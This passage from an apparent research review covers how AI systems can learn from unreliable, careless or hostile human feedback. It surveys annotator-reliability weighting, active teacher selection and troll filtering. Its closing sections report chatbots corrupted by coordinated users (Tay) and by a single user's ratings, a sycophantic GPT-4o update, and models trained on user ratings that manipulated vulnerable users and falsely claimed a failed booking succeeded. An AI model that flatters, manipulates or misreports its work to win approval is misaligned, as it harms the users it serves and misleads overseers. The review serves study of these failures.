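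The first problem would be eased by weights that vary with the situation, so that the same person can count for more on some questions than on others. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Czempin and colleagues (2025) learn such weights in *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise*. They train the weights together with a neural reward model, for tasks in which each decision stands alone. But their main setting assumes that no annotator is hostile and allows no negative weights. They also use a trusted set of comparisons to decide which version of the trained model to keep, so a developer still needs some trusted labels.

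### Estimating the reliability of chatbot annotators

Many developers now train chatbots with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and directly makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. The language model π itself supplies the score difference between two answers y and y′ to a prompt x:

$$d=\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right].$$

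Here π_ref is the model before training, and λ sets how strongly training keeps the trained model close to π_ref. Like the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, DPO treats all labels as equally reliable.

Three recent methods change this. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines Crowd-BT's formula with DPO. RGPO, from *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026), compares several people's labels for the same pair of answers. RW-DPO, from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), gives each comparison its own weight.

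| Method | Does it need to know who gave each label? | Does it need several labels per comparison? | Label errors in the tests | Size of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | Yes | No | Real in the test on MultiPref | 7 and 8 billion parameters |
| RGPO | Yes, or a stand-in | Yes | Real | 7 and 8 billion |
| RW-DPO | No | No | Simulated random reversals | 1.5 billion |

RE-PO alternates between two steps, as Dawid and Skene's method does. It first calculates how likely each label is to be correct. If the annotator's reliability is q and the language model gives the annotator's choice a probability p of being the better answer, the label is correct with probability

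$$w=\frac{q\,p}{q\,p+(1-q)(1-p)}.$$

For an annotator with a reliability of 0.8, w is 0.8 if the model gives the annotator's label a 50% chance of being right, 0.97 if it gives the label a 90% chance, and 0.31 if it gives the label a 10% chance. RE-PO then trains the model on the label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w, so in the last case the reversed label gets more weight. It sets each annotator's new reliability to the average w of their labels and repeats the process. Two people don't need to judge the same pair, because RE-PO compares each label with the language model's prediction.

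The language model may be wrong. If it has picked up a preference for long answers, it will treat the labels of annotators who prefer short ones as errors and learn to disregard them. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers every annotator's true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model's predictions already match the true preferences, which is the goal of training. DPO offers some protection at the start because the new model begins as a copy of the reference model. Every score difference is therefore zero, and the majority sets the initial direction of training, much as in TTP.

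Cao and colleagues applied RE-PO to DPO and three related training methods, using Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. Adding RE-PO to a method generally improved its results, by up to 7.0 percentage points. They also report clear gains on MultiPref, where the labels come from many real annotators.

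### Using several labels for the same answers

RGPO relies less on the language model because it estimates reliability before training. It treats each label as a vote for either answer or for a tie, then uses Dawid and Skene's method to estimate an error table for each annotator and the most probable true preference for each pair. An annotator's reliability score is their probability of voting correctly, averaged over the three possible true preferences. RGPO drops the pairs it estimates to be ties and trains on the rest.

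It also adjusts how strongly each pair affects training. It adds up the reliability scores on each side, ignoring votes for a tie, and converts them into shares P and 1 − P. The agreement score s and the training weight are

$$s=1+P\log_2P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P),\qquad \tilde s=\tfrac12\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda_s}+1\right),$$

where λ_s controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. Suppose five equally reliable annotators vote and λ_s is 1. A unanimous vote gives a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two vote gives 0.51, so the unanimous pair has about 1.7 times the influence. Ordinary DPO would train on both pairs equally.

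The researchers tested RGPO on 10,461 preference comparisons by 227 annotators from MultiPref and on 11,824 from HelpSteer2, where they had only stand-ins for the annotators' identities. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B models with DPO and two related methods. On MultiPref, adding RGPO to DPO raised the Llama model's win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for answer length, and from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult questions. RGPO improved the result in 32 of the paper's 36 main comparisons, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant.

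The largest gains came where training without RGPO had made the model much worse. Training the Llama model on HelpSteer2 with a method called SimPO lowered its win rate on Arena-Hard from 36.9% to 6.1% without RGPO and to 26.1% with it, so a developer would have done better to skip this training.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from knowing who is reliable. When the researchers replaced the reliability estimates with simple voting but still weighted pairs by agreement, the Llama model's AlpacaEval 2 result fell to 35.8%, almost the same as ordinary DPO. The estimation step therefore matters, but it also raised the share of MultiPref pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29%. RGPO drops all ties, so some of the gain may come from leaving out ambiguous pairs. Removing the pairs about which annotators said they were least confident gave only 36.1%, but the researchers did not test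 removing the same number of pairs based on how close the vote was. The HelpSteer2 gains also suggest that some of the benefit may not depend on knowing who is reliable, since a stand-in may combine the labels of several people.

The reliability scores on MultiPref averaged 0.65, but a small group of annotators scored below 0.4. The researchers found that most of this group had labelled very few pairs, so their scores were low mainly because there was too little data to estimate them. A developer who dismissed the lowest scorers would therefore lose mostly new annotators.

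RGPO requires several people to have labelled the same pair. According to the paper, very few public datasets provide this, which is why it tests only two. Collecting five labels per pair instead of one also means the same budget covers a fifth as many pairs, and the paper does not test whether the extra labels are worth having fewer pairs.

### Weighting each comparison instead of each person

RW-DPO is meant for datasets that have one label per comparison and no record of who gave it. It uses Crowd-BT's formula but replaces the annotator's q with a separate weight w for each comparison. The learner accepts the label when w is 1, ignores it when w is ½, and reverses it when w is 0.

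If each label has its own weight, a learner could discount any label that contradicts its predictions. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps every weight at exactly 1 unless the model's scores clearly contradict the label. In their tests on a language model, the weight stays at 1 until the score difference contradicts the label by 0.85 standard deviations, measured in a way that extreme values barely affect. On the first pass, a label contradicted by two standard deviations gets a weight of about 0.66, and one contradicted by three gets about 0.60. With these settings no weight falls below ½, so the method reduces the influence of suspicious labels but never reverses them.

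This caution makes sense, because one label reveals very little. Luo and colleagues prove that if half of all labels are reversed, even a learner that knows the true scores will misjudge whether a particular label is reversed with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}},$$

where d is the true score difference. For a difference of 2, that is 12%. To identify every reversed label among n comparisons, all the differences have to be at least about log n. For 20,000 comparisons this is about 10 points, whereas real datasets contain many pairs of similar answers. Knowing who gave the labels makes the task far easier. If an annotator contradicts a known score difference of 2 five times in a row, this is about 22,000 times as likely from someone who reverses every label as from an honest annotator.

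Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. A reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two were equally good. The table also includes PLC-DPO, which uses a fixed formula to estimate whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie, and rDPO, which is given the true share of reversed labels.

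| Method | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | Not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO's results did not get worse as the number of reversed labels rose, even though it reduced the weight of only 30% to 31% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the other labels. PLC-DPO did equally well, although its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO on data with no reversed labels. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model less confident in its training data generally, rather than from identifying wrong labels.

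Random reversals are also the easiest kind to handle. In a separate simulation with a simple linear model, Luo and colleagues made the reversals depend on a feature of the items unrelated to their quality. RW-DPO did best of the methods they tested, but it removed less than a third of the error the reversals caused. Its average error in estimating the true preferences was 0.53, compared with 0.67 for DPO and 0.17 for a learner given the correct labels.

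## Which teacher should the learner ask next?

Trust weights describe how reliable people were in existing data. A learner that is still collecting data can also choose whom to ask. Papers on this choice call annotators "teachers". Teachers differ in reliability, knowledge and price, so the best one to ask depends on the question and on what the learner already believes.

Most of these papers describe a teacher's reliability with the rationality parameter β, which works like a trust weight that can't be negative. If one option's reward exceeds the other's by Δ, the teacher picks the better one with probability σ(βΔ), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the teacher picks the better option 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time when it is 2. Researchers call this tendency to err more on close calls Boltzmann rationality.

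### What one answer is worth

The value of information of a question is the amount by which the learner can expect the answer to reduce its error. The learner doesn't know the answer in advance, so it works out what it would believe after each possible answer and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, do this for every available teacher and ask the one with

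$$\beta^*=\arg\min_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{I\mid w,\beta}\big[\text{error}(\text{belief after answer } I,\;w)\big],$$

where w stands for the true reward weights, which the learner averages over according to its current belief, and I is the teacher's answer.

Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B, but thinks the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. A teacher who never errs would pick A in both cases, so the learner would learn nothing from the answer. A teacher with β = 1 sometimes picks B, and does so more often if the gap is small. The learner's probability that the gap is 2 falls from 50% to 24% if this teacher picks B, and rises to 59% if the teacher picks A.

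Now suppose the learner knows that the gap is 2, but not which option is better. One answer from the teacher who never errs is enough to find out. The table shows the expected squared error of the learner's best guess of the gap.

| Teacher asked | A is better by 0.5 or by 2 | A is better or worse by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.56 | 4.00 |
| β = 1 | 0.51 | 1.68 |
| β = 2 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| β = 4 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
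| Never errs | 0.56 | 0 |

Price can change which teacher the learner should ask. In the right-hand column, one answer from the teacher with β = 2 leaves an error of 0.28, while five independent answers from teachers with β = 1 leave 0.20. If the more reliable teacher charges more than five times as much per answer, the learner should ask the cheaper ones.

### When a less reliable teacher teaches more

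According to the abstract of Barnett and colleagues' paper, it is "often more informative to query comparatively irrational teachers", but in the paper's analysis this depends on what the learner already believes. A more rational teacher (higher β) is better when the learner has no idea which option is better, or when its belief about the gap between them is very broad. A less rational teacher (lower β) is better once the learner is fairly sure which option is better and needs to know by how much.

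Barnett and colleagues tested their rule on simulated restaurant recommendations. The learner had to estimate how much people value cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food by asking 100 questions, each comparing two random restaurants. It could choose among 21 teachers with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and it knew each teacher's β. Over 100 repetitions, choosing by value of information gave more accurate estimates than always asking the most rational teacher, choosing at random, or always asking the teacher with β = 1. Under this rule, the learner chose teachers with high β values at first and lower ones later.

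However, "less rational" is relative here. With the ranges used in the test, the rewards of two random restaurants typically differ by about 30 points. At that gap, even the teacher with the second-lowest β (0.2) picks the better restaurant more than 99% of the time. The most rational teachers almost never make mistakes, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

A related calculation shows how reliable a teacher should be. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also prove that the most rational teacher isn't always the most informative. They measure what an answer reveals by its Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown number. For a single gap Δ, this is

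$$\beta^2\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big).$$

The learner learns the most about a given gap when βΔ is about 2.4, which means the teacher picks the better option about 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, OpenAI's screened annotators were right only about 84% of the time, so on a typical comparison a more reliable annotator would teach the learner more. The finding mainly matters for lopsided comparisons, and a learner that can choose its questions may do better to ask a reliable teacher about a closer pair.

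It also depends on a measurable gap between the options. When annotators sort items into categories, a mistake doesn't show how much better one option is than another. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews methods for such tasks, many of which pick the annotator with the best expected performance on each item. One method also brings in the weakest annotator so that the expert can teach them.

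### Deciding when to ask

Barnett and colleagues' learner only asks questions. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) consider a learner that must also act, and each question it asks takes time or money. They call this problem a Hidden Utility Bandit, after the "multi-armed bandit", the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines.

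One example is a system that recommends AI conferences to a student. The hidden state consists of how relevant each type of paper is and how often each type appears at each conference. At every step, the system either recommends a conference or asks a particular professor to compare two types of paper. After a recommendation, it sees which type of paper the student got but not how relevant the paper was, so it can learn about relevance only from the professors' answers.

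Suppose papers on applications are worth 8 points, benchmarks 5 and theory 1. One conference has 80% applications and 20% theory, so its average is 6.6. Another has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, so its average is 5.6. If applications were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The three types rank in the same order in both cases, so to pick the better conference, the system also has to learn how large the gaps between their values are.

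Freedman and colleagues' solution, Active Teacher Selection, plans several steps ahead:

1. Keep many guesses about the hidden state, weighted by how well they fit the observations so far.
2. Simulate sequences of recommendations and questions under these guesses. To estimate what happens after the end of a sequence, assume that the system keeps recommending whichever conference then looks best.
3. Take the first action of the most promising plan, update the guesses and plan again.

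A question is therefore worth asking only if its answer might improve later recommendations by more than the question costs. If the same conference is best under every plausible guess, the system has no reason to ask, even though another answer would make its estimates more accurate.

Freedman and colleagues ran this method on 20 simulated recommendation tasks, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. It earned more reward and learned the relevance scores more accurately than baselines that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did much better when it could choose the professor than when one was picked at random.

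These comparisons make the method look better than it is, because the three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first professor guesses at random, and the second is right only about 52% of the time, even with a gap of 7 points. The fixed-period baselines relied on the second professor, and random selection would waste two-thirds of its questions on these two. The results therefore mostly show that it helps to avoid teachers whose answers are almost random.

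They provide little evidence that noisy answers are useful. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the second professor could reveal the size of a gap. But telling with 95% confidence whether applications are worth 8 or 6 would take roughly 100,000 of that professor's answers, compared with about two dozen from a professor with β = 1.

A second simulation, about COVID-19 vaccines, used realistic prices for the questions. The "teachers" were a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test costing $42 and a laboratory test costing $62. Active Teacher Selection identified the best vaccine with few tests. The fixed-period baselines also identified it but tested too much. A baseline that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward on average because it paid nothing for testing, but it never learned which vaccine was best.

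### Finding out how reliable each teacher is

Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner knows every teacher's β. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it by asking all the teachers about the same pair, when the developer already knows which item is better. If a teacher picks the worse item with probability P, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\ln\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right).$$

A teacher who picks the worse option 12% of the time gets an estimated β of about 2.0, and one who picks it 38% of the time gets about 0.5. In a simulation with true β values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell these two teachers apart but not two similar ones.

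Developers may not need a known answer to rank teachers who judge by the same rewards. Yamagata et al., in *Relatively Rational*, estimate the teachers' β values and the items' rewards together. Doubling every β and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so this method finds only the ratios between the β values, which are enough to rank the teachers.

An earlier method estimates reliability while an agent learns to act. In Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, trainers tell the agent whether an action was right or wrong. Each trainer has a consistency C, the probability of giving correct feedback. The agent calculates the probability P₁ that the action is best from the trainer's feedback and its own experience of the task, and then updates its estimate for that action:

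$$C=\frac{P_1h^{+}+(1-P_1)h^{-}}{h^{+}+h^{-}},$$

where h⁺ and h⁻ count how often the trainer called the action right and wrong. If P₁ is 0.9 and the trainer approved six times and disapproved twice, C is (5.4 + 0.2)/8 = 0.70. The agent repeats the two calculations and averages C over the situations it meets.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this in a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose true consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates converged to the true values. A trainer with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, because the agent could reverse the feedback. The agent also received the game's own score, which gave it evidence about who was right even if most trainers were dishonest. A chatbot usually has no such score.

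### Teachers who know some things better than others

A single β per teacher cannot represent someone who judges code well and poetry badly. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on the two recordings the teacher compares. They trained simulated robots with four artificial teachers, each an expert on a different part of the task. The table gives the average final reward over five runs.

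| Who answered, and how the learner chose questions | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, questions with the most uncertain answers | 396 | 259 |
| Best expert, questions with the most uncertain answers | 756 | 890 |
| Best expert, comparisons of similar recordings | 580 | 950 |
| Best expert, both criteria combined | 794 | 939 |

None of the teachers could judge comparisons that spanned two specialities well, so the learner avoided these by asking about similar recordings. This lowered its reward for balancing a pole, possibly because many of the similar pairs were uninformative. Choosing the expert made a much larger difference, but the learner was given the teachers' true expertise, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would be impossible with real people.

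In practice, the learner would have to discover who knows what. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) divides situations into groups and uses the results of past decisions to learn whose advice is good in each group. A teacher's own success at the task is an unreliable substitute for this information. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) found that specialists who performed better than generalists could be worse trainers, because they had little useful advice about situations they rarely met.

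### Tests with real people's judgements

There seems to be no published test in which a learner chose among real annotators while they were working. The closest is Liu, Shi and Sun's experiment with PRISM, an existing dataset that, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers 1,500 people in 75 countries. They divided the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated a separate β for each group on each topic. The learner could then use up to 5,000 comparisons to train a reward model built on Gemma-7b, a Google language model. The reward model picked one of two to four answers to each question, and the table shows the average score people had given the answers it picked.

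| What the learner chose deliberately | Choosing 50 comparisons at a time | Choosing 100 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and teachers | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Teachers only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Questions only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both was best, but it beat random choice by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. Choosing teachers alone beat random choice in one column and did worse in the other. Random choice works the same way at any batch size, yet its two results differ by 0.6 points, which suggests that chance could explain much of the difference between methods.

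The gain was larger on a separate set of easy comparisons from the AlpacaEval benchmark. In batches of 50, accuracy was 79% with random choice, 83% when the learner chose only teachers and 91% when it chose both. But Liu and colleagues fixed the scale of the β values by setting every group's β to 1 on one topic, which assumes that all the groups are equally reliable there. The learner also chose among groups, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it could choose among individuals.

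Active choice can also fail with real labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on crowdsourced judgements of simulated robots, and none did better by choosing its questions than by picking them at random. The paper leaves choosing among annotators to future work. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that a learner should also choose which person or language model to ask. That choice would need reliability estimates for the models too.

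### Mistakes that don't follow the formula

Mistakes reveal the size of a gap only if people make more of them on close calls. Suppose a careless teacher reads half of the questions, answers those correctly and guesses the rest. This teacher picks the better option 75% of the time, whatever the gap. A learner that assumes β = 1 will estimate every gap at about 1.1, even when the gap is really 0.5 or 2, and more answers will only make it more confident in that estimate.

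Barnett and colleagues' rule could make this worse, because it selects teachers with lower β later in training, and a careless teacher appears to have a low β. A developer could not detect the problem by estimating β from a single pair, and would need at least two pairs with clearly different gaps to check that the teacher makes fewer mistakes on the easier one. Freedman and colleagues concede that the Boltzmann formula misses some features of human decisions, but think it works well because people make more mistakes on hard comparisons. Yamagata and colleagues' consistency C suits careless trainers better because, like Crowd-BT's q, it allows for mistakes even when the answer is obvious.

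Another problem is that all these methods assume the teachers share one set of rewards. A teacher who wants something different would look unreliable, and the learner might stop asking them. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased β estimates could exclude whole demographic groups in this way, and recommend auditing the estimates and setting fairness rules for who gets asked.

A hostile teacher can exploit the selection process by answering honestly until the learner trusts them. The learner may then ask them more questions and give each answer more weight. If the gap between two options is known to be 2 and the learner is unsure only which is better, one lie from a teacher with an estimated β of 4 shifts the odds by a factor of about 3,000. Canceling that lie takes four honest answers from teachers with β = 1.

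Yamagata and colleagues' method gradually discounts old evidence, so it could eventually detect the change. But old evidence still has half its weight after 34 updates. The method also keeps only one average per trainer, so it could miss someone who lies only in rare situations. A developer can reduce the risk by giving some questions to a second, randomly chosen teacher without telling the first. This costs more, and it only works if the two teachers aren't colluding.

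## How can a deployed system recognise hostile users?

A company can test paid annotators and dismiss those who cheat, but it can't choose who talks to a public chatbot. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks within hours, and eventually produced its own. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

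If only some users are hostile, a system could still learn from the others, provided it can tell them apart. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta later tested several ways to do this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They call honest users "helpers" and everyone else "trolls", including people who are merely careless.

### Simulated helpers and trolls

Their benchmark, SafetyMix, involves a simpler task than training a chatbot. Users supply and label example messages, and a classifier has to learn from them which messages are safe. Ju and colleagues took messages with known labels from an existing dataset, gave about ten to each simulated user, and changed some of the labels. Half of the users were helpers, who label everything correctly, and half were trolls of a single type. With standard trolls, who reverse 80% of their labels, about 40% of all labels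 are wrong. Each experiment used only 200 training messages, because more would have made the task too easy.

All the filters begin by checking each label against a classifier that has not seen it:

1. Divide the training messages into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on all the others.
2. Use that classifier to predict the labels of the part it was not trained on.
3. Compare the predictions with the users' labels, and remove suspicious data.
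4. Train the final classifier on what remains.

The filters differ in step 3. One removes every message whose label contradicts the prediction. Another removes all messages from any user whose labels contradict the predictions too often. A combined filter removes all messages from the worst users, then removes the remaining users' messages whose labels contradict the prediction.

The last filter gives each message x a score that also depends on its author's other messages:

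$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g(x).$$

Here f(x) is the probability the classifier gives to the label the user chose, g(x) is the average of f over the user's other messages, and α sets how much the message itself counts. The filter removes messages whose score falls below a threshold.

Suppose two users submit the same message and label it safe, and the classifier gives it a 60% chance of being safe, so f is 0.6. If α is 0.5 and the first user's other messages average 0.9, the first user's message scores 0.75. If the second user's other messages average 0.2, the second user's message scores 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps the first and removes the second. At α = 1, a user's other messages have no effect. The paper's text gives α = 0 for this case, which contradicts its formula.

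The table shows the final classifier's error rate, averaged so that safe and unsafe messages count equally. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the error rate if a filter removed exactly the right data.

| What the trolls do | No filter | Remove single messages | Remove whole users | Remove both | Blended score | Bad data known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls, only helpers | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
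| Reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Reverse 80% of labels on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Label carelessly, often at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Write only subtle abuse and label it safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

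The combined filter did best or tied for best against every type of troll except the last. Against standard trolls, it removed 83% of the wrongly labelled messages, but only 54% of the messages it removed were wrongly labelled. If 80 of the 200 labels are wrong, the filter removes about 123 messages, 57 of them correctly labelled. About 14 of the remaining 77 messages have wrong labels, so the share of wrong labels falls from 40% to about 18%.

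When there are no trolls, the combined filter raises the error rate from 4% to 5% because it removes some honest data. That small increase is acceptable if a developer expects many trolls, but unnecessary if there are hardly any.

### When the filter learns from the trolls

None of the methods helped against "gaslight trolls", Ju and colleagues' term for users who submit only subtle abuse and label it safe. Their messages contain no obvious insults, so a classifier can recognise the abuse only from its meaning. The helpers in this test supply only ordinary messages, so no subtle abuse in the training data has a correct label.

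The classifier that checks the labels learns from the same data, so it can learn to classify subtle abuse as safe. Its predictions then match the trolls' labels and conflict with those of helpers who correctly label other messages unsafe. The filter for single messages caught only 12% of the wrong labels, and 71% of the messages it removed were correctly labelled. Only soft bootstrapping, which removes nothing and trains partly on the classifier's own predictions, did no harm. Its error rate was 21%, the same as with no filter.

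Removing whole users raised the error from 21% to 38%, which is harder to explain. According to the paper's detection figures, this filter removed 63% of the wrongly labelled messages and no correctly labelled ones, which should have lowered the error. The error rates are averages of ten runs, each with only about 20 users, so a few bad runs may have had a large effect.

The damage could also be greater than Ju and colleagues found, because they measured errors only on ordinary messages. A classifier that had learned to accept subtle abuse could still do well on that test if it recognised obvious insults.

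### Rude users on a real chatbot

In August 2022 Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States, who could give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, report that crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those, or about one in eight of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. People who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more, and user-level filters rely on this pattern.

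Ju and colleagues tested the blended score on 527 messages from 81 of these conversations. For several values of α, it identified poor messages more accurately than a score based on each message alone. However, these users had not labelled their messages, so the researchers used an existing safety classifier's score in place of f. The test therefore shows that a user's other messages help to identify rude or unhelpful ones, but not that the method can identify dishonest ratings.

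Rudeness is a poor predictor of dishonesty. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 BlenderBot 3 conversations. They classed 26% of the conversations as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. They then asked crowdworkers to judge the chatbot's answers, including many that users had rated.

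| What users did with the answer | Judged good, ordinary conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Gave no rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked it off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked it inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

A like indicated a better answer than usual in both adversarial and other conversations, though the difference was smaller in adversarial ones. Complaints that an answer was off topic were about equally reliable in both. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations is genuine. People who insult a chatbot may still tell the truth about its answers, so a developer who ignored all their ratings would lose useful data.

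The crowdworkers' judgements are an imperfect standard. In an earlier check, they agreed with 79% of users' dislikes but only 70% of users' likes. Shuster and colleagues counted an answer as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. If each crowdworker independently dislikes 10% of good answers, this rule alone would count 27% of good answers as disliked, even when users honestly liked them.

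Xu and colleagues also tested whether removing unreliable users improves a reward model. They trained one on 94,428 thumbs ratings, and it classified answers as good or bad with 80.7% accuracy. Removing users who contradicted the model's predictions too often, as in SafetyMix, raised accuracy only to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings raised this to 89.2%.

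The comparison favours the crowdworkers, because their judgements also determined the correct answers in the test. Still, the filter closed less than a sixth of the gap between user ratings and crowdworker labels. It may have missed many bad ratings, but the abusive users seem to have been quite honest, so most of the gap probably had other causes. For example, crowdworkers and users may judge answers by different standards.

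### How few users are enough?

SafetyMix assumes that half of the users are trolls, which makes each rating that contradicts the classifier strong evidence that the user is hostile. Suppose honest users contradict the classifier on 20% of their ratings and hostile users on 80%. If half of all users are hostile, a user whose first rating contradicts the classifier has an 80% chance of being hostile. If only 1% are hostile, that chance is about 4%, and it takes four contradictions in a row to raise it to 72%.

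Many users never provide that much evidence. Only 31% of BlenderBot 3's users in Xu and colleagues' data rated anything. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings. The sample does not represent all ChatGPT users, but it suggests that a developer will know most about the heaviest users and little about anyone else. ChatGPT's interface also did not let people change a submitted rating, so honest users could not correct a mistake that might later count against them.

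These limits matter more if a few hostile users can do serious harm, which may depend on how the system learns. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single ordinary user's ratings can cause lasting changes in a language model's behaviour for all users. Every SafetyMix experiment involved far more people than this, and a filter that lets through an occasional hostile user would not be enough.

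*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives a guaranteed upper limit, for one training method, on the probability that a dishonest party changes the final model. The number of preferences the party must control in each round to have a substantial effect grows with the square root of the number of users. This gives a large service some protection, since an attacker needs about ten times as many preferences if the service has a hundred times as many users. But relative to the number of users, that is only about a tenth of what the attacker needed before, so a rule that tolerates a fixed percentage of hostile users could become unsafe as the service grows.

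### Honest users can reward harmful answers

Even a perfect filter for hostile users would let through some misleading feedback, because honest people sometimes give high ratings to answers that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

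OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It added that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse. OpenAI did not report testing the ratings on their own, so it is unclear how much of the increase in sycophancy they caused.

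User approval also affected the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A filter for hostile users would probably not have prevented this, since the misleading approval came at least partly from ordinary users.

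The harm can also be confined to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Some users asked for advice about temptations such as drug use or violence, and only 2% of them gave high ratings to answers that encouraged giving in. After training, the models encouraged those users to give in and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

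The chatbot distinguished users by clues in the conversation, such as signs that a person was gullible or depended on it. General tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because the chatbot behaved harmfully only with a small group of users. Adding safety examples to the training data did not help much, even when they made up 75% of it.

The susceptible users were not trying to corrupt the chatbot. If they contradicted a classifier often enough, a SafetyMix filter might protect them by removing their ratings, but it would wrongly class these victims as trolls. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to judge conversations and discard those with harmful answers before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but not reliably.

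In one task, the chatbot had to book a flight or something similar, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Without the judge, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the judge, it stopped lying about the booking but learned a subtler way to avoid a bad rating. It talked users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather.

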